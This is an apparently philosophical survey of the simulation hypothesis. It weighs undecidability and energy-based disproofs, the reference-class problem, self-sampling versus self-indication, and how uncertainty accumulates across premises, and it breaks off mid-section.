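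Chalmers relies on a similar view of meaning when he claims that simulated tables are real. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* considers people whose minds have always received their inputs from a simulated world. Their word "table" refers to the computational process that causes their experiences of tables, so they are right that there are tables. On this reading, the simulation hypothesis is a claim about the underlying nature of our world, and the meaning of "table" doesn't make it false. Chalmers (2024), in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, also maintains that we can't know we are not simulated.

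Hanley (2016) disputes whether this helps against scepticism, citing how ordinary words for kinds of things work. If "tree" refers only to things with a certain biological make-up, simulated trees might not count as trees. But this dispute is about how many of our beliefs would be true in a simulation, and settling it would not show that we are not in one.

### Theorems about proof

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, call the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible rather than merely implausible". They rely on theorems about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements, so a computer can check any proof in it. The theorems apply to systems that can express ordinary arithmetic and are consistent, meaning they never prove both a statement and its denial.

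- Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in the system.
- His second shows that the system cannot prove its own consistency.
- Alfred Tarski's theorem shows that nobody can define, in the system's own language, what it is for its statements to be true.
- Gregory Chaitin's theorem is about complexity, which he measures for a string of digits by the length of the shortest program that prints it. For each system there is some limit, and the system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity is above that limit, although nearly all strings are more complex than that.

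From these theorems, Faizal and colleagues argue:

1. If the ultimate theory of physics is algorithmic, meaning that a computer could derive all its results, then it is a formal system of this kind and there are truths it cannot prove.
2. Those truths include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
3. So a complete account of reality needs something non-algorithmic to settle them.
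4. Every simulation is algorithmic.
5. So our universe is not a simulation.

The argument depends on a step from unprovable truths to physical facts that no computer could reproduce. Faizal and colleagues assert this connection without deriving it. They define "true" statements as those that are true of the natural numbers, so Gödel's theorem gives them an unprovable truth about numbers. They do not show how to turn it into a truth about a black hole. They also misstate Chaitin's theorem, claiming that a system can neither prove nor disprove any sufficiently complex sentence. But a sentence stating that a specific random billion-digit number equals itself is extremely complex, and its proof is trivial.

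Even if some physical facts were unprovable, a computer might still be able to produce them. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. People can build a working computer out of these cells, so no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Yet a laptop can easily run the game, because it only has to count neighbours to work out each step. *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation* makes the same objection.

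Suppose a computer were running a Game of Life pattern large enough to contain intelligent beings. They could discover the rules of their world, notice that Gödel's theorems apply to any theory that includes those rules, and conclude that no computer could be running it. They would be wrong, and Faizal and colleagues do not explain why the same reasoning should work better for us.

Faizal and colleagues also cite undecidable problems from physics. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every quantum system of a certain kind, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. But this result concerns an infinite family of problems as a whole. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, so some algorithm gets each individual fact about a black hole right. A commenter in *Universe can't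 be a simulation?* (2025), a forum discussion of the paper, asks why the simulating computer couldn't just pick a random value when it came to an undecidable statement.

Redden concludes that a simulation would be certain to fail only if nature performed "hypercomputation", meaning that what happens next depends on the answer to a problem that no ordinary computer can solve. Nobody has found such a physical process. *Can we debug the Universe?* (2009) had already stated that if the Church-Turing thesis is false, so that nature can compute more than any ordinary computer can, then no ordinary program could simulate the whole universe.

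Even the discovery of hypercomputation would not prove that we are not simulated. With *hypercomputation*, the universe would exceed ordinary computers, and its inhabitants could build "hypermachines" to simulate what ordinary computers cannot, so it would no longer be true that every simulation is algorithmic.

Faizal and colleagues propose that part of nature is non-algorithmic. They add a "truth predicate" to physics, which in effect picks out true statements that no algorithm could list, and they suppose that it exists in nature much as curved space does. Faizal told SciTechDaily that a complete description of reality requires non-algorithmic understanding, which "by definition is beyond algorithmic computation". A universe with a non-algorithmic part could not run on an ordinary computer, but defining such a part gives us no reason to think that our universe has one.

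One argument cited for this view comes from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. They hold that human mathematicians cannot be computers, because mathematicians can see the truth of Gödel's statements, which a consistent formal system can express but cannot prove. The usual objection is that we can see that such a statement is true only if we know that the system is consistent. The system can itself prove that if it is consistent, the statement is true, so we have not yet shown that we can do anything it cannot.

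*A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) uses related mathematics to support a very different conjecture, that the problem of proving our universe is a simulation is undecidable. If that is right, logic will not prove the simulation hypothesis, but that is no reason to think the hypothesis is false.

### A disproof that the press invented

In 2017, popular articles reported that the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin had proved we are not living in a simulation, which the two had never claimed. They were studying quantum Monte Carlo, a method that uses random sampling to calculate the properties of quantum systems on ordinary computers. For some systems, the calculation produces negative numbers where it needs probabilities, and the sampling no longer makes sense. Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that for certain systems of this kind,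 no "local" change in how the system is described removes the problem.

To get a disproof from this, one would have to argue that ordinary computers cannot efficiently simulate these systems, that our world contains them, and that anyone simulating us would need to do so efficiently on an ordinary computer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Because you asked*, finds four separate gaps, any of which would be fatal:

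- The result is about one method, and others might work.
- Most computer scientists believe that ordinary computers can't efficiently simulate every quantum system, but nobody could prove it without first solving a major open problem.
- Simulators could use quantum computers.
- They could also take their time. If the computer needed a trillion years to produce one second of our experience, we would not notice the delay.

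### How much energy would it take?

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from the physics of information. There is a limit to how much information a region of space can contain, and it depends on the region's size and energy. Erasing a bit also uses a minimum amount of energy, which is lower at lower temperatures. Vazza assumes that the computer is as cold as empty space is today, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and considers three simulations. (An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule.)

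| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail | Information | Energy to encode it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ ergs |
| The Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | 2.6 × 10⁵⁹ ergs |
| A low-resolution Earth | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4.3 × 10³⁵ ergs |

The smallest detail in the first two cases is the Planck length, far below anything that physicists can measure. Simulating the visible universe at this resolution would take more than 10³⁰ times the energy it contains, which is about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ ergs. Simulating just the Earth would mean converting a cluster of several hundred thousand stars into energy, then using roughly the same amount again at every time step.

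The low-resolution Earth includes only as much detail as scientists have probed. The IceCube observatory at the South Pole detects high-energy neutrinos, particles that can pass through the planet. The most energetic have a wavelength of about 10⁻²¹ centimetres, so Vazza requires the simulation to be that detailed throughout the Earth. Encoding this would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, which an advanced civilisation might manage.

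The difficulty is speed, because the computer would have to update every bit about 10³¹ times per simulated second to follow such a neutrino. Vazza supposes that the simulators use a tiny black hole as their computer, since that is the fastest kind physics allows. Even that would need between 1.3 million and 100 million years to simulate one second, depending on its temperature. (He gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but his 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds comes to 1.3 million.) As Aaronson observed, a slow simulation is still possible. But even at the fastest of these speeds, simulating a century would take about four quadrillion years, so nobody could run the vast numbers of simulations that Bostrom has in mind.

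Vazza also tries a more generous assumption, that the time steps only need to be as short as the shortest interval anyone has measured. Simulating one second then takes at most about three hours, but the computer uses about as much power as a merger of galaxy clusters or a bright quasar releases, and all of that power has to pass through a microscopic black hole.

His argument comes down to this:

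1. Anyone who simulates us must compute at least the whole Earth, in as much detail as our experiments have probed anywhere.
2. In a universe with our physics, nobody could do this at a useful speed.
3. So nobody in a universe with our physics is simulating us.

The calculations support the claim about what is possible with our physics, but the claim about what simulators must compute has much less support, even though it accounts for nearly all of the estimated computation. Vazza's low-resolution Earth needs about 4 × 10⁸² bit updates for each simulated second, whereas Bostrom estimates that simulating all the human brains in history would take at most about 10³⁷ operations in total.

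### Does a simulation only have to look right?

In his original paper, Bostrom agreed that nobody could simulate the entire universe down to the quantum level without radically new physics. In his FAQ, he says critics such as Vazza overlook that a simulation only has to convince the people inside it. He gives the same reply to people who cite Ringel and Kovrizhin. He argues that simulators could generate convincing results without computing the underlying physics, and could alter the readings of measuring devices if necessary.

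Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. In a post setting out their case, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they compare a simulation to a video game, which shows the player a wall without modelling its molecules. On this view, the neutrinos would take very little computation. Physicists at IceCube observe a pattern of light in the detector, so the simulators could calculate a plausible pattern and leave out the neutrino's journey through the planet. The post also contains the press's exaggerated account of Ringel and Kovrizhin.

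Vazza anticipates part of this. He accepts that physics cannot rule out a simulation of only one person's brain, with everything else a detailed hallucination. But if many people share a consistent world, he thinks the simulators need a model of that world. In his view, once those people do experiments, the model quickly grows into something like his low-resolution Earth. Edge and Brown reply that he merely asserts this. They think the simulators need consistency only where somebody is looking. Vazza (2026) joked on the social network Mastodon that the two sides could go on forever accusing each other of missing the point, and said he stood by his view.

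Neither side has calculated how much energy it would take to simulate a world that is merely convincing to its inhabitants. Edge and Brown infer that it would take far less than any of Vazza's figures, but they give no estimate. Still, Vazza is claiming an impossibility, so he needs to show that no method using less energy would produce the same readings, and he has not done so.

Simulators could not fake everything. Bostrom's paper makes an exception for devices that use unobserved microscopic processes to produce results we can check. Suppose a quantum computer finds the factors of a very large number. Anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer, so the simulators must have found the correct factors somehow. In the comments on his post, Aaronson says one could see this as a reason to build large quantum computers, because they might refute the idea that we live in a simulation that only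 approximates quantum mechanics when it needs to. They would not rule out simulators who have quantum computers themselves.

Another common reply to Vazza, which he largely accepts, is that the world outside may have different physics. He generated a million imaginary universes, randomly varying six quantities, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, over 20 orders of magnitude. In some of them, a civilisation could run the low-resolution Earth in real time with power equivalent to one nuclear reactor, though these universes were all very different from ours. If the form of the laws can also differ, he thinks the question cannot be tested. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, he compares us to conscious characters in the video game Pac-Man, who would measure energy in "Power Pellets" and never guess there was a third dimension. So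 even if all his premises are true, he has ruled out only simulators whose physics resembles ours.

These two replies differ greatly in how much of the simulation argument they leave intact. Anyone who says that a simulation only has to look right can keep Bostrom's estimates, because the simulators may still live under our laws of physics. But this reply still weakens the argument somewhat. Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, thinks that settling for a low-resolution approximation undermines the simple intuition behind the argument. One reason to agree is that the intuition depends on simulated worlds being just like the world that runs them. If they are full of shortcuts, we need some further reason to think that the people inside would have experiences like ours, especially when they do physics.

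The appeal to different physics weakens the simulation argument much more. Bostrom bases his estimate of what a planet-sized computer could do on the physics we observe, and both he and Thomas rely on that physics when they consider the case in which we are unsimulated and the world we see is the outside world. So if Vazza were right about how much simulators must compute, he would have found a sim blocker. This would not prove that we are unsimulated, but it would remove the main reason to think that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones. Replying that computers elsewhere might be unimaginably powerful would keep open the possibility that we are simulated, but would leave us with no way to estimate how many simulated people there are.

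## Disagreement over which observers to count

If logic and physics leave the simulation hypothesis open, its probability depends partly on which observers we count. Bostrom counts people with humanlike experiences, and Thomas counts people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. Other choices give very different probabilities from the same facts.

Suppose the unsimulated world contains 100 billion people with broadly human experiences. They have 10 quadrillion posthuman descendants, whose experiences are quite unlike ours. These descendants run 99 ancestor simulations of 100 billion people each. The simulations are good but not perfect. One unsimulated person has exactly the experiences I am having now, and no simulated person does.

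| Reference class | Unsimulated | Simulated | Share simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conscious beings | about 10 quadrillion | 9.9 trillion | 0.1% |
| People with broadly human experiences | 100 billion | 9.9 trillion | 99% |
| People with exactly my experiences | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The figures of 0.1 percent and 99 percent are easy to reconcile. If a woman starts by counting all conscious beings, her odds of being simulated are about 1 to 1,000. But she also has to consider that she isn't a posthuman, which is true of every simulated person but of only about one in 100,000 unsimulated beings. That makes her odds of being simulated 100,000 times higher, or 99 to 1.

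Suppose an observer already knows what her world contains, and no simulated person in it shares her exact experiences. If she should use the fact that she isn't a posthuman when deciding which observers to count, it is hard to see why she shouldn't also use the exact details of her experiences. Choosing which observers to count, known as choosing a reference class, then amounts to choosing how much of her evidence to use. If she uses all of it, she seems to learn that she isn't simulated.

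### White rooms, squid-people and a bookshelf

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a series of imaginary cases to examine when we can ignore such details. In one, you wake up in a white room with a 3 written on your hand. According to a sign, someone created ten people, nine of them simulated, put them all in rooms like yours with identical signs, and numbered them 1 to 10 at random. If you believe the sign, you should be about 90 percent confident that you are simulated. Nobody else has a 3, but your number has nothing to do with whether you are simulated.

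In another case, the sign also says that the nine simulated people are squid-people with tentacles for arms, and that the unsimulated person is human. You look down and see human arms. If the sign is true, you are unsimulated, no matter how many squid-people there are.

Bostrom's argument requires our situation to be like the rooms with random numbers, but Carlsmith thinks it is closer to the one with squid-people. When he pictures the future, he starts with the world he sees, including the particular books on his shelf, and then adds the simulations his descendants might run. However accurate they try to be, they will have no record of which books he owned, so nobody in their simulations will see that shelf. Only one person in the world he has pictured sees those books, so he can tell which person he is.

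Carlsmith calls an argument "Type 1" if it tries to show that you don't know where you are in the world you believe in. He thinks such arguments work only if that world contains other people with exactly your observations. But he doesn't think a detail of what he sees, such as his bookshelf, proves that he is unsimulated. Suppose a scientist is about to press a button that will create nine simulated people with experiences exactly like hers. She should worry that she is already one of them. She then remembers that her equipment can't copy the random speckles of light in her visual field, so the simulated people will see different speckles. It would be silly for her to stop worrying for that reason, and just as silly to start again if she found a note saying that a student had fixed the equipment.

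A defender of the Type 1 argument could tell us to ignore the speckles and the bookshelf but keep the rest of our picture of the world, including the number of simulations. Carlsmith sees no principled way to do this. Suppose a government passes a law that all simulated people must be squid-people, and everyone expects it to enforce the law. If we can use this law as evidence that we are unsimulated, we should be able to use the bookshelf too. If we can't use either, we need to explain why we can still use our estimate of how many simulations there will be. Birch made a similar complaint about selective scepticism.

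### Comparing worlds instead of people

Carlsmith prefers what he calls a "Type 2" argument, which relies on the idea that similar worlds containing your observations should get similar priors. Suppose that before you had observed anything, you learned that the world contains one unsimulated twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, and then saw a photograph of a bookshelf that exists in only one of these centuries. You would have no reason to expect it in the unsimulated one rather than any other, so you should give equal priors to ten possible worlds, which differ in where the bookshelf is. Seeing the bookshelf in front of you later doesn't favour any of these worlds, because it exists in all of them. They therefore remain equally likely, and you are simulated in nine of the ten.

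The bookshelf no longer helps, because being simulated now means living in a different world from the one you had pictured. However, the argument requires only that we be at least nine times as confident that we are simulated as that we are the original people in a world with nine such simulations. We can do that and still think we are probably not simulated, if we give both possibilities very little credence and believe instead that there are sim blockers.

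The same reasoning undermines any reassurance a law about squid-people might give us. A world where humans simulate nine planets of squid-people resembles one where another species simulates nine planets of humans and misleads them into thinking they will one day simulate squid-people. If we have no reason to think the human planets are more likely to be real, we should still worry that we are simulated, despite the law.

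Carlsmith is still wary of Type 2 arguments, partly because it is unclear which worlds count as similar. Suppose our descendants plan to simulate only people who are much happier than we are. In the corresponding world where we are simulated, the people who run our simulation are much less happy than we are. To compare the two worlds, we would need some idea of how happy people tend to be across all possible worlds. Different ways of measuring happiness could give different answers, as length and volume did for the cubes.

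He also worries that large numbers could outweigh almost any evidence. Suppose you think the world where you are unsimulated and humans simulate squid-people is ten times as likely as *each* of the worlds where you are in a particular simulation. If there are 1,000 simulations, those worlds together are still 100 times as likely as the unsimulated one.

Suppose that simulations seem out of the question because they would take too much computing power, everyone agrees to ban them, and an asteroid is about to wipe out humanity. An advanced civilisation might still simulate enormous numbers of worlds that look like ours from the inside. Unless we consider such a civilisation extraordinarily improbable, the same reasoning suggests that we are in one of its simulations. Evidence about computing power or extinction would then hardly matter.

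We could avoid this result by comparing only worlds with equal numbers of people. Carlsmith accepts that we can do this, but suspects it hides the problem. In his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), he nevertheless favours simulation arguments that don't rely on empirical assumptions, for example about how much computing power advanced civilisations will have.

### Two rules for worlds of different sizes

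Bostrom gave names to two rules that people use when they don't know how many observers exist:

- **The self-sampling assumption:** you should reason as if you were a random member of a reference class of actual observers.
- **The self-indication assumption:** you should take your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers, in proportion to how many there are.

In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, the physicist Olum uses a thought experiment to compare ways of counting observers. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You then find that your room number is 10 or lower.

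| | Credence in heads before you see the number | Credence in heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | 50% | 99% |
| Self-sampling with self-indication | 1% | 50% |

Everyone has such a low number if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred does if it landed tails. Learning your number therefore multiplies the odds of heads by 100. Under self-indication, you should already have favoured tails by 100 to 1, because there would be 100 times as many people if the coin landed tails, so the odds are now even.

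The doomsday argument has the same structure. In the earlier example, our birth rank favoured a total of 200 billion humans over 200 trillion by 1,000 to 1. Under self-indication, we should first favour the larger total by 1,000 to 1, because it means a thousand times as many people exist. The two factors cancel, leaving the odds we would have given on ordinary grounds.

Olum defends self-indication by imagining a large pool of volunteers. If an experimenter picks either ten or a thousand of them at random, being picked is evidence that she picked a thousand. It would not be evidence if she had guaranteed you a place, but she couldn't have guaranteed places to all thousand people if she might have picked only ten. Since everyone picked should reason the same way, he thinks existing is more like being picked at random than like being guaranteed a place. One might reply that nobody picked us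 from a pool of possible people.

Self-sampling alone has some bizarre consequences. Suppose a nearby star has a 90 percent chance of exploding, which would damage the Earth without killing everyone. We resolve to colonise space if and only if the star explodes. Colonising space would greatly increase the number of people who ever live, so if the star exploded, we would be among a tiny, early fraction of humanity. Self-sampling therefore makes us confident that the star won't explode, even though our plan can't affect it.

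### The presumptuous philosopher

Self-indication has a strange consequence of its own, which Bostrom regards as a reason to reject it. Suppose physicists are about to do an experiment to decide between two equally plausible theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because self-indication already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely. Even if the experiment favoured the other theory by a million to one, the philosopher would still favour the theory with more observers by a million to one.

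Olum thinks the philosopher is right if the theories really were equally likely before we considered the number of observers. But he suggests that perhaps we shouldn't treat them as equally likely. We trust a stranger's promise less as the promised reward grows, and we might similarly give a theory a lower prior the larger the universe it predicts. If the prior falls in exact proportion to the number of observers, the philosopher no longer has a reason to favor the larger universe. This would solve the problem, but the exact proportion looks chosen to produce the right answer.

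Carlsmith prefers self-indication to self-sampling and thinks we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion. One reason is that self-sampling can make people just as presumptuous. Suppose God tosses a fair coin. He creates one person in a red jacket however it lands, and also creates a million people in blue jackets if it lands tails. Someone who sees that her own jacket is red, and relies on self-sampling alone, will put the odds at a million to one that the coin landed heads.

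Self-sampling also depends on the reference class. Olum changes his example so that God creates ten humans if the coin lands heads, and ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You are one of the humans. Your credence in heads should be 99 percent if chimpanzees belong to the reference class and 50 percent if they don't. You would therefore need to know whether chimpanzees count as observers, even though you already know that you are human.

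The effect on the simulation hypothesis can be large. Take the world with 99 simulations and 10 quadrillion posthumans, and compare it with a world where 100 billion people live and then die out, without any posthumans or simulations. Suppose we initially find these two worlds equally likely. Our credence in being simulated should then be as follows:

| | Class: people with broadly human experiences | Class: all conscious beings |
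|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | 49.5% | 0.1% |
| Self-sampling with self-indication | 98% | 98% |

In the world with posthumans, only about one conscious being in a thousand has human experiences. So under self-sampling, if the reference class includes posthumans, our human experiences are strong evidence that we live in the world without them.

With self-indication, the class makes no difference. The statistician Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, shows why. Self-indication multiplies the prior of each world by the size of the class, and self-sampling then divides by it:

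prior × size of class × (number of people with your evidence ÷ size of class) = prior × number of people with your evidence

The size of the class cancels, provided that the class includes everyone who could have observed what you have.

Self-indication also affects the choice between the two ways of using a 1 percent credence in Thomas's argument. Suppose our outright starting credence is 1 percent that there are a million simulated people for every unsimulated one, and 99 percent that there are no simulated people. If the number of unsimulated people is the same either way, self-indication makes the odds 10,000 to 1 that we are simulated, which is Thomas's result. If we use self-sampling alone, with people like us as the reference class, our credence that we are simulated stays at about 1 percent. Anyone who finds the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning unacceptable therefore has a reason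 to resist Thomas's conclusion.

### Could the doomsday argument fail and the simulation argument succeed?

In *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument* (2013), the philosopher Peter Lewis agrees that the two arguments have similar structures, but says they differ enough for the simulation argument to succeed and the doomsday argument to fail. *A note on the doomsday argument* (2010) traces the doomsday argument's failure to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle.

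In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake up. Others answer 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

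Suppose she then learns that it is Monday. If she started at 1/3, her credence in heads rises to 1/2. If she started at 1/2, it rises to 2/3, which seems too high for a fair coin, particularly if the experimenters haven't tossed it yet.

Learning our birth rank is like learning that it is Monday in the Sleeping Beauty problem. If we answer 1/3 to that problem, we should favour a long future for humanity before we consider our birth rank, and learning the rank returns us to our ordinary estimate. In the simulation argument, by contrast, we never learn that we are unsimulated, so nothing cancels the high credence that we are among the simulated majority.

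*Why doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments* reaches the opposite verdict, using doomsday reasoning against the simulation hypothesis. It defends this partly by claiming that its reference classes are more robust than Bostrom's. The claim has some appeal, since we know that humans exist and that we are human, but nobody knows whether conscious simulated people are possible.

The two-world example suggests why people disagree. If we use self-sampling alone and count posthumans as observers, doomsday reasoning makes a future full of simulators improbable, and so makes the simulation hypothesis improbable too. If we add self-indication, the doomsday argument no longer works and we are probably simulated. Bostrom's own argument assumes less than either, because he applies his bland indifference principle only after supposing that a certain fraction of people are simulated. Both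 rules allow this, so someone can accept his three possibilities without deciding whether the doomsday argument is sound.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal thinks we should abandon both assumptions, along with the reference class, and instead take into account everything we know, including all our memories. A weather forecaster can safely ignore the name of her kindergarten teacher, but in puzzles like these we can't easily tell what is irrelevant, and including irrelevant information does no harm.

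In his method, the evidence is that *someone* with exactly your memories exists, not that this person is you. He calls it "Full Non-indexical Conditioning" because it leaves out indexical information, which is information about who or where you are. Suppose each person has a tiny chance of having exactly your memories. A world with twice as many people is then almost exactly twice as likely to contain someone who has them. His method therefore favours more populous worlds, as self-indication does, but without using a reference class.

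It also undermines the doomsday argument. Your memories include your birth rank, say 100 billionth. The chance that the 100 billionth person has your other memories is the same whether humanity ends soon afterwards or lasts a million years.

In the two-world example, Neal's method again gives a 98 percent probability that we are simulated, if simulated and unsimulated people are equally likely to have our memories. Seeing the bookshelf doesn't help here either because, as in Carlsmith's Type 2 argument, we are asking how likely each world was to contain someone who sees it.

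Neal can't entirely avoid the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. He thinks the philosopher may well be right if the competing theories agree about the size of the universe and disagree only about how common observers are. If they disagree about its size, he thinks we can't draw a clear conclusion from the case.

Neal's method also requires a universe small enough that nobody else is likely to have your exact memories. The observable universe should easily meet this requirement. If each of a brain's 100 billion neurons stores one bit, there are about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories. Neal estimates that the observable universe would contain only about 10⁴² observers, even with generous assumptions about alien life. But an infinite universe might contain someone with every possible set of memories, in which case the fact that someone has yours would tell you very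 little.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, started from Neal's proposal but came to disagree with it. (This is the astronomer Geraint Lewis, not the philosopher.) To the evidence that someone with the memories of a woman called Alice exists, they add that Alice is the one "selected" from all the observers there are. Neal had considered this and rejected it because he thought it required everyone to have some mysterious essence apart from their memories. Brewer and colleagues reply that selection needn't be a real process, just as we can give each of three doors a probability of 1/3 of hiding a prize without knowing how someone chose the door.

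They reject Neal's method because of what it implies about alien life. Suppose Alice has spent her life in a prison cell and has no idea, even to within many orders of magnitude, how likely life is to arise on a suitable planet. Under Neal's method, she can infer from her own existence, with 99.9 percent confidence, that the chance is greater than one in a thousand. That seems like a lot to learn without any evidence from outside her cell. With the selection step added, she can rule out only the possibility that observers are so rare that there would probably be none anywhere.

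The selection step also brings back the doomsday argument, because it divides the probability of each hypothesis by the number of people who will ever live. Brewer and colleagues accept this and call the effect mild, but in the earlier example it was a factor of 1,000.

They also claim that the choice of reference class doesn't affect any substantive conclusion, as long as the class is large enough for the question. Suppose Alice is Welsh and wants to know what share of people are Welsh. That share equals the proportion of people who live in the United Kingdom multiplied by the proportion of UK residents who are Welsh. Her being Welsh is evidence that both proportions are high, so widening the class from UK residents to all people just adds another proportion to estimate.

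The arithmetic is right, but the claim fails in the two-world example, where Brewer and colleagues' method agrees with self-sampling alone. The class of people with human experiences contains everyone whose simulated status is in question, and gives a 49.5 percent probability of being simulated. Brewer and colleagues could object that this class is too small, because the worlds also differ in how many posthumans they contain. Including posthumans lowers the probability to 0.1 percent. But suppose the class also includes insects, and each world contains the same 100 quintillion unsimulated ones. People with human experiences then make up about 100 times as large a share of the class in the world with simulations as in the other world, and the probability rises to 98 percent.

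This happens because the proportions are linked, so evidence about one is evidence about the others. Brewer and colleagues allow for this link in their mathematics, but their result then depends on our priors about how many beings of every kind there are. The mathematics doesn't determine which of those beings we should count.

### Infinite populations

If there are infinitely many simulated and infinitely many unsimulated people, the fraction of people who are simulated is not defined in the ordinary sense. Bostrom deliberately left this problem out of his original paper, but suggests in his FAQ that we could use densities instead. We choose a point in space and time, draw a sphere around it, and find the fraction of observations inside it that belong to simulated people as the sphere grows without limit. If that fraction settles to 99.9 percent, we treat that as the proportion. Since we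 might be simulated, he would center the sphere on the computer at the bottom level of reality that runs our simulation.

The result can depend on how we count observers. Suppose space expands forever, and the number of regions that contain civilisations doubles every billion years. Suppose also that each region produces 1,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one, but the simulated people live ten billion years after the unsimulated ones.

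- If we take one region at a time and follow it to the end of its history, 99.9 percent of people are simulated.
- If we count everyone who has lived anywhere up to a certain date, and then move the date forward, the figure is about 49 percent. At any date, only one region in 1,024 is old enough to have produced its simulated people.

Both methods eventually include every person, and neither is obviously wrong. Bostrom's expanding sphere is another way of choosing an order. If there are several disconnected universes, a sphere that starts in one will never reach the others.

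Cosmologists call the question of which observers to count the "measure problem". *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) explains that Boltzmann brains raise this problem because they keep accumulating in the distant future and, on the most straightforward count, come to outnumber ordinary observers. According to *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025), nobody has fully solved the problem, though most approaches lead to similar conclusions. The paper also mentions the view that we shouldn't treat ourselves as random observers in a given volume of space.

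Bostrom points out that the same difficulty arises even if we set simulations aside. In a large enough universe, observers somewhere make every possible observation, including the mistaken ones, so we can learn from an experiment only if we can say that some observations are more typical than others. This is a good reason to think that some way of counting observers must be right, but not that Bostrom's is.

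### What could settle the choice?

As Norton and Adlam point out, no random process assigned us our lives, so we can't use one to decide which observers to count.

Requiring consistency can rule out some choices of which observers to count. Neal proposes that two people who share all their information should reach the same conclusion. Suppose there are 100 women in separate rooms, and a fair coin decides whether an experimenter creates 100 men or only one. Each man shares a room with a different woman. A woman who counts only women and finds a man in her room should be 99 percent confident that there are 100 men, because if there were only one, she would have had a 1 in 100 chance of meeting him. The man, if he counts only men, stays at 50 percent because he would have met a woman in either case. They would still disagree after sharing all their information, which violates Neal's requirement.

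If both use self-sampling and count everyone, they agree on about 98 percent. If they add self-indication, they agree on 99 percent whichever reference class they use. The test therefore rules out using self-sampling with a reference class that excludes one's companion, but it doesn't show which of the remaining methods is right.

Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior. Neal objects that a prior expresses a belief about the world and a reference class does not, so the choice of reference class shouldn't affect what we believe about the world. It has no effect under self-indication or Neal's own method, but both give more weight to universes with many observers.

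*Against Many Worlds* (2026) casts doubt on whether any argument could settle if we are living in a simulation. The paper is mainly about an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality, and it addresses why an observer should expect to be in one branch rather than another. It concludes that we can't derive such probabilities from the structure of the physical world, and that adding any other principle amounts to assuming the answer. It suggests the same is probably true of the simulation hypothesis.

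Disagreement over which observers to count may matter less when we take a world's population as given. If someone accepts that 99 percent of people with human experiences are simulated, and that her other evidence is irrelevant, she should be 99 percent confident that she is simulated. This holds under either self-sampling or self-indication, even if she starts by counting posthumans or insects. Choosing between worlds with different populations is harder, because the two rules give different results even when people share all their evidence and start with the same priors.

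## Disagreement over how much confidence survives possible mistakes

We may have chosen the wrong rule for counting observers, and the head count doesn't account for that possibility. If simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones by 999 to 1 and the rest of the reasoning is correct, we should be 99.9 percent confident that we are simulated. But our overall confidence also depends on how likely the reasoning is to contain a mistake, and on what we would believe if it did.

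### How doubts add up

Let a claim's uncertainty be 1 minus its probability. In a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty can't exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Philosophers associate this result with Ernest Adams, who developed it, but Patrick Suppes proved it first, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013).

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, uses a matchbox to explain how probable a conclusion must be, given the probabilities of its premises. Suppose the box has length 1 and two broken matches have lengths 0.9 and 0.8. End to end, the matches would measure 1.7, so they fit lengthwise only if they overlap by at least 0.7. Similarly, if two claims have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7. Any conclusion that follows from them is at least that probable.

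An argument that we are living in a simulation could easily need six premises: that computers can be conscious, that civilisations could build computers powerful enough to run the simulations, that some survive long enough to build them, that some of those want to simulate their ancestors, that they run enough simulations to make simulated people the vast majority, and that we belong to that majority. If our credence in each premise is 0.9, the six uncertainties of 0.1 add up to 0.6, so our credence in the conclusion should be at least 0.4.

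The chance that all six premises are true may be higher than this minimum, depending on how the possible mistakes are related:

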